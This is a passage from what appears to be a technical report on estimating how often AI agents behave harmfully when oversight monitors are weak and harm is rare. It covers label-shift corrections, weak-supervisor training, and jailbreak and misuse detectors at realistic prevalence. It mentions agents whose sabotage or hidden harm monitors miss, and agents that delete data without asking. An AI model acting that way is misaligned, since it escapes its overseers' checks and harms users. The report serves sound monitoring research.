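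To find out why maximum likelihood usually outperforms black-box estimation, Garg and colleagues applied it to the coarse summaries from the confusion matrix. The two methods then did about equally well. When maximum likelihood used the detailed probabilities, its mean squared error was between a half and a tenth as large. Its advantage therefore comes from the detail in the predictions, not the likelihood calculation.

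In one of their simulations, the two classes followed bell curves the same distance apart as those in the running example, with one class at 1% of the new data, and maximum likelihood had the lowest error at every sample size. Using the full scores also gives the lowest error in a calculation for the running example. With 10,000 transcripts and exact knowledge of the student's behaviour on each class, the standard error is 0.25 points using the full scores, 0.32 using the best single threshold, and 0.39 using the threshold that flags 5% of harmless transcripts.

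### Regularized and newer estimators

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues introduced the regularized version in 2019. Its penalty pulls the ratios between new and old class shares towards 1, which stabilizes the estimate when there are too few data to determine it. The penalty therefore assumes that the share of positives is close to the share in the labelled data. If half the labelled examples are harmful, moving the estimate a twentieth of the way from 1% towards 50% raises it to 3.5%. The penalty is safer when the labelled data have a low share of harm.

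*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) gives a range of plausible values for each class's share, whereas older methods return one number with no indication of its reliability. The method treats both the shares and the confusion matrix as uncertain. It also assumes that similar classes have similar shares and similar patterns of error, so the estimate for a class with few examples can use data from related classes. A company could use this to estimate rates for several related kinds of data theft. With only the two classes "harmful" and "harmless", there is no related class to use, so the main benefit is the range of values.

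LEIP, a method by Zhang and colleagues, first counts the labels of the most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining examples in order of confidence, adjusts each prediction to the current class shares, and adds the most probable label to the count. On CIFAR-10 with bias-corrected calibration, a moderate shift and 2,500 labelled images, LEIP's squared error was 0.00057, compared with 0.00123 for maximum likelihood and 0.00147 for the regularized estimator.

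LEIP depends on an accurate classifier that is confident about most examples, including rare-class ones. The student in the running example does not meet this condition, and counting its most probable labels would give a prevalence of 0.15%, as in the first round of self-labelling.

### Where the assumptions fail in oversight

All these corrections require the supervisor or student to treat each class in the new data as it did in the labelled data. New kinds of harm break this condition. Suppose half of the harmful transcripts now involve a method of sabotage that the supervisor catches only 20% of the time. The share of transcripts it flags falls to 5.4%, and the correction, which still assumes it catches 70% of harmful transcripts, gives a prevalence of 0.6% instead of 1%. A kind of harm that the supervisor flags no more often than harmless behaviour adds nothing to the estimate, however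 common it is.

Changes in harmless behaviour can distort the estimate more, because most behaviour is harmless. If a new tool made ordinary sessions look slightly more suspicious and the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 6%, the estimated prevalence would increase to 2.5% with no change in the amount of harm.

People can also measure error rates only on transcripts they can judge. Suppose half of the harmless transcripts are short and simple, with a false-positive rate of 3%, and the other half are too complicated for people to check, with a rate of 7%. A calibration set of simple transcripts would give a rate of 3% and an estimated prevalence of 4%. Lee and colleagues discuss letting error rates vary with features such as the length of a response. That would help if people could check some transcripts of every length, but it cannot give a rate for a group that nobody can check.

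Calibration labels can contain errors too. Suppose reviewers read a random sample and recognize only half of the harmful transcripts. They label the other half harmless, so when the supervisor correctly flags some of these, its flags count as false alarms. The measured false-positive rate rises to 5.3%, and the corrected prevalence is 0.5%, the same figure the reviewers would have reported without the supervisor. If they recognized none of the harmful transcripts, the estimate would be zero. The correction therefore estimates the share of transcripts that reviewers would recognize as harmful, which may be much lower than the real share, as Anthropic's test of permission requests suggests.

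Showing reviewers the judge's verdict also biases their labels towards it, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict.

### When the supervisor's labels are the only ones

The hardest case for these methods is having no labels known to be correct. Suppose the student has learned to predict the supervisor's labels, and its average prediction is 5.65%. Running the maximum-likelihood algorithm on the same transcripts, with that average as q, gives 5.65% in every round. Black-box estimation gives the same answer if its confusion matrix compares the student's predictions with the supervisor's labels. Both methods treat the supervisor's labels as correct, so neither can show that most of the flags are wrong.

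*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) works out what can be learned from noisy labels alone. It combines and extends earlier work by Scott and others (2013) and by Scott (2015). In its framework, the flagged and unflagged transcripts are two different mixtures of the same two classes, harmful and harmless. In the running example, 87.6% of the flagged transcripts are actually harmless and 0.3% of the unflagged ones are harmful.

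Without further assumptions, many explanations fit such data equally well, even with unlimited transcripts. One is that every label is correct and the prevalence is 5.65%. Another reverses the meanings of "harmful" and "harmless". Blanchard and colleagues proved that two conditions leave only one explanation:

- **Limited noise.** The two shares of wrong labels must add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 0.88. This rules out the explanation with the classes reversed.
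- **Mutual irreducibility.** Neither class may contain a hidden portion that is distributed exactly like the other class. There must be transcripts that are almost certainly harmful and others that are almost certainly harmless.

The suspicion scores in the running example meet both conditions. If the supervisor's errors are random within each class, the predictions of a student that fits the weak labels range from the false-positive rate, 5%, to the true-positive rate, 70%. Someone could read both rates off the student's lowest and highest predictions and apply the Rogan–Gladen formula without any correct labels. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon et al., 2015) also shows that noisy labels alone are enough to estimate the error rates.

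The upper extreme is hard to observe when harm is rare. A prediction of 69% would require a score above about 5.4, and 10,000 transcripts would probably contain none that high. The estimate may also improve too slowly to be useful, because a method that is certain to reach the right answer with unlimited data can still need an impractical amount to get close to it. *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation* (Scott, 2015) bounds how fast the error falls, but only by adding an assumption about the distributions.

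The lower extreme looks easier to estimate, because harmless transcripts are plentiful. The supervisor flags 5.03% of the less suspicious half of the transcripts, which is very close to the true false-positive rate. If the true-positive rate is known, using this figure would give a standard error of about 0.36 points for the prevalence, much better than calibrating on 1,000 harmless examples. But this works only if the supervisor raises false alarms equally often on innocent-looking and suspicious-looking transcripts. If the false-positive rates were 4% on the former and 6% on the latter, the method would use 4% and give a prevalence of 2.5%. Blanchard and colleagues exclude such errors from their theory, but a supervisor is likely to make them, since suspicious-looking transcripts are the natural ones to flag by mistake.

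Ranking transcripts by how likely they are to be harmful takes less information than estimating how many are harmful. Menon et al. proved that a student can maximize its AUROC using noisy labels without knowing their error rates. A company could therefore have a student that ranks transcripts well and still be unable to tell how many are harmful.

Mutual irreducibility is also doubtful for AI agents that hide what they do. Suppose a fifth of the harmful transcripts look exactly like ordinary sessions. Under the only explanation that satisfies both conditions, these transcripts are harmless and the prevalence is 0.8% instead of 1%. Blanchard and colleagues call this solution maximal denoising, because it makes the two classes as different as the data allow. Noisy labels alone are not enough to determine whether the hidden fifth exists.

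## Putting an estimated share back into training

A developer who has estimated the real share of positives can use that estimate in place of the assumed share q. The estimate can set the threshold that hardens predictions, or it can be used in the training targets, the loss or the choice of examples. It will usually be somewhat wrong. In the running example, calibrating the supervisor on 1,000 harmless and 50 harmful transcripts left a 95% interval for the share from zero to about 3.2%. A useful repair therefore has to work even when the estimate is off by a factor of two or three.

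### A threshold at the estimated share

The simplest repair to the auxiliary confidence loss moves the hardening threshold, so that the estimated share of predictions lies above it instead of half. If the student ranks the 10,000 transcripts by its suspicion scores and α is 0.75, the results are:

| Estimated share | Positive pseudo-labels | Correct ones | Student's average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
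| 0.5% | 50 | 22 | 1.8% |
| 1% (correct) | 100 | 32 | 2.2% |
| 2% | 200 | 44 | 2.9% |
| 3.2% | 320 | 53 | 3.8% |
| 50% (original loss) | 5,000 | 98 | 39% |

An estimated share of positives that is three times too high still works much better than assuming one half. But even the correct share leaves two thirds of the positive pseudo-labels wrong and the student's average prediction at twice the prevalence, because the supervisor's false alarms enter through the weak labels. An estimate of zero is much worse than one that is too high, since it leaves no positive pseudo-labels and the student collapses into one class again. Calibration can easily give a zero or negative estimate, so the developer needs to set a minimum above zero.

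The corrected threshold also fails if the code computes it from a small batch. With batches of 32, rounding up to one positive per batch labels 3.1% of transcripts positive whatever the estimate was, and rounding down labels none.

At a prevalence of 1%, 1,000 recent predictions would include 10 positives on average, but the actual number varies by about three in either direction. A threshold from 10,000 predictions is considerably steadier, but the student changes more while the longer window fills. If all its log-odds rose by 0.5, a threshold from the old predictions would mark 174 transcripts as positive instead of 100. For a dataset of this size, it is safer to pause training at intervals, score every transcript with the current student, and keep the resulting pseudo-labels until the next scoring.

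### Correcting the targets

Distribution alignment can use the estimated share instead of the share in the labelled examples. If the student's predictions average 1%, an estimate of 0.5% would lower a 10% target to 5%, and an estimate of 3.2% would raise it to 27%. The order of the targets stays the same, so a moderate error is easy to correct later.

*SimPro* (Du, Han and Huang, 2024) re-estimates the class shares during training, and is designed for semi-supervised learning in which the shares in the unlabelled data are unknown. It starts by assuming equal shares. After each pass through the data, it averages the confident pseudo-labels, moves its estimate towards that average, and uses the new estimate to produce the next pseudo-labels. Because the average covers a whole pass, small batches are not a problem.

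The confidence cut-off biases the average, though. With a cut-off of 0.95, a calibrated student in the running example would average over only the 9,607 transcripts whose predictions meet it. Their average probability of harm is 0.45%, less than half the prevalence, because the cut-off excludes most of the harmful transcripts.

Du and colleagues also bounded the extra error caused by a wrong estimate for two classes. It is at most the error in the share divided by 2φ(1 − φ), where φ is the true share of positives in the labelled and unlabelled data combined. On balanced data, misjudging the share by one percentage point adds at most two points of error. When φ is 1%, the same mistake could add up to about 50 points.

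### Logit adjustment

A logit is the number that a classifier computes before converting it into a probability. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, revived an old correction that shifts each class's logit according to how common the class is. The shift can come after training or be part of the loss. With two classes and a share p of positives in the training labels, the version in the loss trains

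f(x) = σ( z(x) + ln[p/(1 − p)] )

The added constant accounts for the prior odds, so z(x) learns only the log-likelihood ratio. If the prevalence changes, a developer can add a different constant.

If p is wrong, training largely compensates. With p set to 3% instead of 1%, z settles 1.1 lower and the sum stays the same. The mistake matters only when someone uses z alone or combines it with a different prior.

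Menon and colleagues use z alone because they want to minimize the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates in each class. In the running example, their rule would flag the same transcripts as the uncorrected student trained on balanced data, and most of those transcripts would be harmless. The rule suits a benchmark that weights all classes equally, but a developer with few reviewers would want a higher threshold.

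They recommend multiplying the shift by a tunable number, τ, because neural networks are often miscalibrated. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025) proved in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* that the loss is no longer guaranteed to minimize the balanced error when τ differs from 1. They proposed two new families of loss, one logit-adjusted and one class-weighted. The guarantee for the logit-adjusted family weakens at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share of the rarest class, while the guarantee for the class-weighted family weakens in proportion to 1/√p. When p is 1%, these factors are 100 and 10. The class-weighted family also performed slightly better in their most imbalanced experiments.

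The class shares a model has learned can differ from those in its labels. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) therefore bases the shift on the model's average prediction. This raised the accuracy of six existing methods by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet-LT, an unbalanced version of ImageNet, and of another six by 0.4 to 1.7 points on iNaturalist.

A weak supervisor's errors are harder to remove. For a student that fits the supervisor's labels in the running example, shifting the log-odds so that an average of 5.65% becomes 1% gives:

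| Transcript | True probability of harm | Student's prediction | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | About 0% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Suspicion score of 2 | 6.9% | 9.5% | 1.7% |

The predictions now have roughly the right average, but individual predictions are still wrong because false alarms add a constant to the probability rather than to the log-odds. Logit adjustment also relies on the label-shift condition, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out, and a few examples of a rare class may not represent that class well.

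### Class weights

Weighting the loss by the inverse of each class's share makes both classes count equally. If the labels are correct and 1% of transcripts are harmful, each harmful transcript counts 99 times as much as a harmless one. Most batches of 32 would then contain no harmful transcripts, while in a batch with one, that transcript would carry 76% of the total weight. This can make training unstable.

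In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) found that weighting or resampling from the start also produced worse internal features than ordinary training. They trained without weights first and added them later, when the learning rate (the size of each update) was lower.

Weighting the loss can also have almost no effect. A large model may fit all of its training labels perfectly, and once the loss on an example is near zero, multiplying it by 99 changes little. Menon and colleagues prefer logit adjustment partly for this reason.

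With weak labels, weighting amplifies the supervisor's mistakes. Balancing the labels would require a weight of about 17 on each flagged transcript, and 88% of the extra weight would go to harmless transcripts flagged by mistake.

Combining two corrections can overshoot. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested class-balanced sampling and logit adjustment on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100:

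| Correction | All classes | Most common classes | Rarest classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 31.4% |

A developer who has already balanced the training data should set p to one half in the logit-adjusted loss, which makes the shift zero.

### Separate cut-offs and a permitted range

A single confidence cut-off excludes nearly all examples of a rare class, so Nam and colleagues gave each group its own. They fixed the cut-off for the smallest group, counted the examples that passed, and raised the other cut-offs until every group contributed the same number. They counted over the whole training split, which avoids the small-batch problem, but requiring equal numbers is again a balance assumption.

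An estimate of the share of harmful transcripts could replace the equal numbers of positives and negatives. With an estimate of 1%, the student could train on its 30 most suspicious transcripts as positives and its 2,970 least suspicious as negatives. About 16 of the 30 positives would be harmful. With an estimate of 3%, it would use 90 positives, but only about 30 of them would be harmful. Overestimating the share thus adds more wrong labels than right ones.

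A developer can set a permitted range for the share instead of choosing a single value. Mann and McCallum's penalty, which pulls the student's average prediction towards an expected share, could stay at zero while the average is between 0.5% and 3%, and grow outside those limits. The lower limit prevents collapse and the upper one rules out an even split. Within the range, the weak labels determine the average. In the running example they average 5.65%, so they would push the student to the upper limit unless the developer corrected them first.

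### A modified confidence loss

The following algorithm combines several of the repairs described above. It is not a published method and has not been tested in experiments.

1. Estimate the prevalence, π̂, and a lower and upper limit for it, with the lower limit above zero.
2. Replace each of the supervisor's labels with the probability of harm it implies: TPR · π̂/μ_w for flagged transcripts and (1 − TPR) · π̂/(1 − μ_w) for the rest.
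3. Train the student on these probabilities alone for the first fifth of training.
4. Score the whole dataset. Give a pseudo-label of 1 to the most suspicious transcripts, up to the lower limit, and 0 to all those below the upper limit. Leave the transcripts in between without a pseudo-label.
5. Train on the blend of corrected weak labels and pseudo-labels, weighted by α. For transcripts without a pseudo-label, use the corrected weak label alone.
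6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, and stop if the student's average prediction leaves the permitted range.

In the running example, step 2 turns a flag into a probability of 12.4% and the absence of a flag into 0.3%, which average exactly 1% across all transcripts. With limits of 0.5% and 3%, step 4 gives 50 transcripts a positive pseudo-label and 9,700 a negative one. The 250 in between include about 30 harmful transcripts, which the original loss might have pushed towards the wrong label. With α = 0.75, the student's average prediction would be about 0.7%, compared with 39% under the original loss.

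The individual predictions would still need recalibration, because the 50 positives get targets of at least 0.75 although only 22 of them are harmful. The algorithm also depends on the student's ranking after step 3. If the student ranks long sessions highest, the number of positive pseudo-labels will be correct, but they will go to long sessions.

### Resampling by rough labels

Canavan and colleagues suggested using a weak classifier's labels to rebalance the training data for unsupervised methods. In the running example, pairing the supervisor's 565 flagged transcripts with 565 random unflagged ones gives a set that is balanced according to the supervisor's labels but only about 6% harmful, with 70 harmful transcripts in the flagged half and about two in the other.

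This is still an improvement. The variance that the harmful class contributes, π(1 − π), rises from 4% to 24% of its value on balanced data, which would make harm easier for methods such as principal component analysis to find. But resampling also makes other features more prominent. If all the false alarms come from sessions in which the user asked the agent to delete files, those sessions make up 44% of the new set. An unsupervised method that looks for an even split would probably pick out file deletion instead of harm. Canavan and colleagues warned that prominent unrelated features could defeat rebalancing.

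Stricter selection can make the set balanced. About 53 of the 101 flagged transcripts with a suspicion score above 1.3 are harmful. However, selecting on the score also narrows the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless transcripts, from 2 in the full data to 0.6 in this subset.

The closest large test of this idea comes from domain adaptation, where a model learns from labelled data of one kind and unlabelled data of another. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 methods on 560 pairs of datasets, covering images, text and tables, and randomly changed the class shares in the unlabelled data. When the change was severe, most methods did worse than a model that ignored the unlabelled data.

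They then added two steps to each method. Before every pass, they resampled the unlabelled data so that the model's own predicted classes were equally common. After training, they estimated the real class shares and adjusted the predictions to match. The two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the class shares had changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the shares had stayed the same.

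The second step matters particularly for transcripts. On the text datasets, the best overall approach was to train on the labelled data alone and adjust the predictions afterwards. However, those labels were all correct, and a weak supervisor cannot provide labels without errors.

### Results with unknown class shares

Early semi-supervised methods for unbalanced data assumed that the unlabelled examples had the same class shares as the labelled ones. ACR (Wei and Gan, 2023) relaxed this assumption. *Keep It on a Leash* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes ACR as comparing the estimated shares with a few predefined patterns, such as equal shares or the labelled shares in reverse order, and adjusting the logits according to the distance. If 10% of the labelled transcripts were harmful, those patterns would give harmful shares of 10%, 50% and 90%, none close to 1%. SimPro then removed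 the predefined patterns.

CPG, a method by Hou and colleagues, bases its logit adjustment on class counts from its own training set instead of estimating the class shares of the unlabelled data. It trains on the labelled images for 30 passes, then gradually adds unlabelled images whose pseudo-labels are confident and agree across two distorted copies of the image. It counts the images in each class as the training set grows, and these counts are correct only if the pseudo-labels are correct.

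In *Beyond Distribution Estimation*, Hou, Ma and colleagues (2026) present SAGE, a method that relies on similarities between images, which they found more reliable than pseudo-labels when labels are very scarce. SAGE trains its final classifier only on true labels, while a separate classifier learns from the pseudo-labels and is discarded after training.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 in the unlabelled data and an arbitrary order of common and rare classes. The first column comes from the CPG experiments and the second from the SAGE experiments.

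| Method | About 1,000 unbalanced labels | 40 labels, four per class |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch (no correction) | 62.2% | 51.4% |
| ACR | 60.6% (without its predefined patterns) | 56.4% |
| SimPro | 65.8% | 16.2% |
| CPG | 82.1% | 52.4% |
| SAGE | Not tested | 66.0% |
| True labels for every image, with logit adjustment | 87.0% | 85.2% |

With about 1,000 labels, CPG beat the best earlier method by 16 points and came within five points of training on fully labelled data. Its advantage disappeared with 40 labels, and SimPro's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. The estimate of class shares depends on the quality of the classifier that produces it, and correcting with a poor estimate can be worse than not correcting at all. Results in the second column also varied by several points between runs.

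SAGE outperformed the leading earlier methods by an average of 8.5 points across five datasets. On photographs of house numbers with an imbalance ratio of 150, it reached 84.1%, 24 points above the next best method. The gap was smaller when labels were plentiful. ImageNet-127 has an imbalance ratio of 286. With a tenth of its images labelled, SAGE scored 53.8%, CPG 50.4% and SimPro 46.9%.

The newest methods also deal with classes that are missing from the labelled data, as a new kind of misbehaviour would be. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (Yuan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) moves uncertain examples towards a central region of the model's internal features, away from all the known classes. It improved on earlier methods by at most 3.25 points. *LoFT* (2025) tackles a similar problem by fine-tuning large pre-trained models, whose pseudo-labels tend to be better calibrated.

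These benchmarks include classes as rare as harmful transcripts. At a ratio of 100, the rarest of the ten classes makes up about 0.4% of the unlabelled images. But that class counts for only a tenth of the accuracy on a balanced test set, and false alarms about it are far fewer there than they would be at its real share. The methods also start from correct labels, so the gains may not carry over to a student trained by a weak supervisor.

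### Spending the effort on true labels

The reviewers who would calibrate the supervisor could instead label the transcripts most likely to be harmful. A random sample of 300 would contain about three harmful transcripts. If the supervisor's and student's errors are independent within each class, the 300 flagged transcripts with the highest suspicion scores would contain about 68.

Reviewing all 565 flagged transcripts would remove every false alarm and leave 70 confirmed positives. Only 0.3% of the remaining labels would be wrong. The prevalence would also be much easier to estimate, because the calculation would no longer depend on the false-positive rate, which is the main source of uncertainty. The estimate would be 0.7% divided by the true-positive rate, so a true-positive rate anywhere from 50% to 90% would put the prevalence between 0.8% and 1.4%.

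Reviewing the flagged transcripts does not find the 30 harmful ones that the supervisor missed. Labelling another 100 transcripts, the unflagged ones that the student ranks highest, would find about 11 of those 30. Any type of harm that neither model detects would still be labelled harmless.

The SAGE experiments suggest that a few extra labels can improve accuracy more than the choice of method does. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, adding 30 labels, to go from one to four per class, raised SAGE's accuracy from 43.0% to at least 62.4% and CPG's from 32.1% to at least 49.8%. With one label per class, SAGE led its closest competitor by only 5.7 points. But the benchmark supplied the labels evenly across classes. Finding four examples of a class with a share of 0.4% by random labelling would take about 1,000 labels, which is why a supervisor's flags are useful even when most of them are wrong.

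Nam and colleagues also needed few group labels. On a collection of celebrity photographs, their method used group labels for only 993 images, compared with 182,637 for full labelling, to reach a similar accuracy in the worst-performing group. However, they already had correct class labels for all the images. Seventy confirmed positives would also be far more than the one to ten Tyagi and Heimersheim used to train their probes.

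None of these experiments compares the two uses of reviewers' time with a weak supervisor and a prevalence of 1%. The calculation favours reviewing the flagged transcripts whenever people can judge them reliably. When they cannot, their labels would distort both the student's training and the prevalence estimate, so a wide permitted range is safer than a precise share based on those labels.

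## Testing a student when harmful cases are rare

A developer who repairs the training also needs to test whether the repair worked. Canavan and colleagues warned that when nobody has correct labels for the real task, an unsupervised method can fail silently until it fails catastrophically. A student trained with the wrong share of positives can fail the same way even when some correct labels exist, because most of the usual measures don't show the error.

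### What the usual measures miss

The table shows results for the student from the running example at different thresholds, with the student's ranking of the 10,000 transcripts unchanged. Agreement is calculated on the assumption that the student and the supervisor make independent errors within each class.

| Student flags | Accuracy on all transcripts | Accuracy on a balanced test | AUROC | Agreement with supervisor | Recall | Precision |
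|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.0% | 50% | 0.92 | 94% | 0% | (none) |
| 15 transcripts | 99.0% | 55% | 0.92 | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| 136 transcripts | 98.4% | 68% | 0.92 | 94% | 37% | 27% |
| 5,000 transcripts | 51% | 74% | 0.92 | 51% | 98% | 2% |

Accuracy on a balanced test is highest in the last row, where the student catches 98 harmful transcripts and raises about 4,900 false alarms. Only half of a balanced test is harmless examples, so wrongly flagging half of them lowers accuracy by only 25 percentage points. Accuracy on all transcripts has the opposite bias and is nearly the same for a calibrated student as for one that flags nothing.

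These problems also affect PGR. The supervisor scores 82.5% on the balanced test. The ceiling is a model trained on true labels at the real prevalence. It flags only transcripts that it rates as more likely harmful than not, and it scores 55%. The student that flags half of all transcripts then gets a PGR of 0.3, which looks like modest progress even though the student and the ceiling both scored below the supervisor. If PGR is computed from accuracy on all transcripts instead, a student that flags nothing gets 0.99. Burns and colleagues avoided these problems by balancing both the training and the test data, which also removed the error that assuming the wrong share of harmful cases would cause.

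AUROC is the same in every row because it ignores the threshold. It also averages over every possible false-positive rate, including rates that would produce more false alarms than any review team could check. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's probe experiments with 50 to 150 positive examples, adding many negatives raised AUROC for dishonesty by only 0.007, but it raised the share of dishonest answers caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 4.1 percentage points. On unfamiliar text messages, AUROC for spam fell by 0.011 and recall fell by 5.9 points.

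The student that flags half of the transcripts would stand out by its low agreement with the supervisor, but a perfect detector (94.75% agreement) scores almost the same as one that flags nothing (94.35%).

The student's own confidence is an even worse measure, because the loss trains for it directly. A student that fits the blended targets predicts about a 77% probability of harm for the upper half of the transcripts and 1% for the lower half. Its average confidence in its answers is about 88%, but only 51% of them are right. A student that has collapsed to answering "harmless" for every transcript can be almost 100% confident.

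### What to report instead

Recall at a fixed low false-positive rate measures the part of the ranking that a developer can use. In the running example, the student catches 64% of harmful transcripts at a false-positive rate of 5%, 37% at 1% and 14% at 0.1%. This recall doesn't depend on the student's own threshold, so a drop in it means the ranking has got worse.

Precision at the real prevalence shows what reviewers would face at the threshold the developer actually intends to use:

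precision = TPR · π / [TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)]

The student's average prediction on random transcripts should also be close to the estimated prevalence. Computing the average requires no labels, and even a poor estimate of the prevalence can expose a large error. For example, an interval from zero to 3.2% is wide but still rules out an average of 39%. A match is much weaker evidence than a mismatch, since a student that had collapsed to "harmless" could also average 1.4%.

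A balanced test set is still fine for some purposes. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested every probe on equal numbers of positives and negatives, which doesn't distort AUROC or recall at a fixed false-positive rate. But accuracy, precision and average predictions from such a set can mislead if they are used without adjustment.

### How many harmful cases a test needs

For a recall of r, the number of harmful cases that gives a chosen standard error is

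n = r(1 − r) / (standard error)²

Estimating a recall of 70% with a standard error of 5 points requires 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² = 84 harmful cases. Finding that many by random sampling takes about 8,400 transcripts at a prevalence of 1% and 84,000 at 0.1%, and someone has to label all of them correctly. Even then, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 80%.

Comparing two students takes more harmful cases than testing one. If the students read separate cases, a developer needs about 290 harmful cases per student to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% recall. Giving both students the same cases usually reduces this number.

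Harmless examples are easy to find, but measuring a low false-positive rate takes many of them. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 25,000, which would produce 25 false alarms. At such low rates, evaluators can no longer safely assume that random transcripts are harmless. With the threshold set at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the student would flag about 24 of the 10,000 transcripts, 14 of them harmful. Counting all 24 as false alarms would more than double the measured rate. Reviewers can correct this by reading only the 24 flagged transcripts.

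### How rare bad behaviour is in deployment

Some recent figures from deployed chatbots are far below 1%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) used an automated grader to measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations in which a chatbot could distort a user's view of reality, and for signs that users were vulnerable.

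OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of coding agents. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past tasks with the new model, simulated the tool responses, and had a monitor grade the results for severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

The last column shows how many random examples it would take to find 84 cases.

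| Source | Behaviour | Rate | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severity 1 or 2 | 13.6% of tasks | 620 |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Severe user vulnerability | About 0.33% of conversations | 25,000 |
| Williams and colleagues | Fabricated facts | 0.32% of responses | 26,000 |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% of conversations | 110,000 |
| OpenAI | Severity 3 or above | 0.063% of tasks | 134,000 |
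| Williams and colleagues | Disallowed self-harm content | 0.0037% of responses | 2.3 million |

The choice of severity level alone changes the coding agent's rate by a factor of more than 200. None of the 54,218 tasks reached severity 4, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000. OpenAI reports that only false positives and synthetic tests have ever triggered that level, so the monitor's recall can't be measured on real cases.

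Most of these rates count flags, so they need the same correction for errors as a weak supervisor's rates. The severity-3 figure is based on 34 flags, and a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would produce 27 flags on the same number of tasks even if every task were harmless.

Sample size also limits which behaviours a search can find. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 responses and wanted to be nearly certain of seeing each kind at least ten times. That required an expected count of 20, or a rate of 2.9 in 100,000, so they could not be as certain of finding rarer behaviour. In a related study, OpenAI replayed roughly 100,000 public conversations with newer models. In a sample of that size, a behaviour with a rate of one in 100,000 would appear once on average and would be absent 37% of the time.

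### Monitors at realistic prevalence

Detectors that look similar on balanced data can differ greatly on real traffic. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared several on 105,000 samples. PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard are ready-made safety classifiers. The judge is a prompted Llama model, and the activation classifier uses a Llama model's internal activations. The first two columns give the measured rates for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. The precision figures follow from the formula above.

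| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | False-positive rate | Precision at 50% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 48.5% | 0.4% | 99% | 55% | 11% |
| LlamaGuard | 28.9% | 3.0% | 91% | 9% | 1.0% |
| Llama as judge | 60.0% | 4.4% | 93% | 12% | 1.3% |
| Activation classifier, threshold 0.5 | 71.2% | 6.8% | 91% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Activation classifier, threshold 0.9 | 59.5% | 3.7% | 94% | 14% | 1.6% |

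At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 99 in 100 flags from most of these detectors would be wrong. PromptGuard 2 did much better, but missed more than half of the jailbreaks. It also caught only 37% of plainly harmful requests, while LlamaGuard caught 97%. The best threshold for the activation classifier varied widely between datasets, so a threshold tuned on one benchmark may give quite a different false-positive rate elsewhere.

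The kind of harmless traffic also matters. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested activation probes for detecting requests to carry out cyberattacks. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job.

| Rate | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
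| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

If 5% of harmless traffic were security questions and the rest were ordinary coding requests, both detectors would have a false-positive rate of about 1.0%. Flash would raise fewer false alarms than the probe if the share of security questions were lower, and more if it were higher. At a 1.0% false-positive rate, if 0.1% of traffic were harmful, about 8% of flags would be correct.

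Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate, because attacks are rare. How much a single missed attack counts relative to a false alarm then depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, there are 999 harmless requests for each attack, so a missed attack counts about as much as 100 false alarms. If one request in 100 is an attack, it counts only about as much as ten.

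Two-stage systems can reach much lower false-positive rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a month-long trial on real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a probe that uses little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. The whole system would have refused 0.05% of requests, so even if every refusal had been a mistake, the false-positive rate would have been only about 0.05%. The refusal rate does not show how many harmful requests the system missed.

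### Enriched samples and how to reweight them

Because random sampling finds so few harmful cases, developers add more from other sources. The cheapest source is a language model that writes new examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o mini generate spam from one to ten real messages. For their best probes, doubling the number of positives with generated spam helped about as much as doubling it with real spam, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 with generated spam made the probes worse. Some of the generated messages were also very similar to each other.

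Near-copies are a problem in a test set too. If 84 synthetic cases are slight variations on ten real ones, they may carry little more information than the ten. The standard error of a 70% recall would then be closer to 14 percentage points than to the 5 expected from 84 independent cases.

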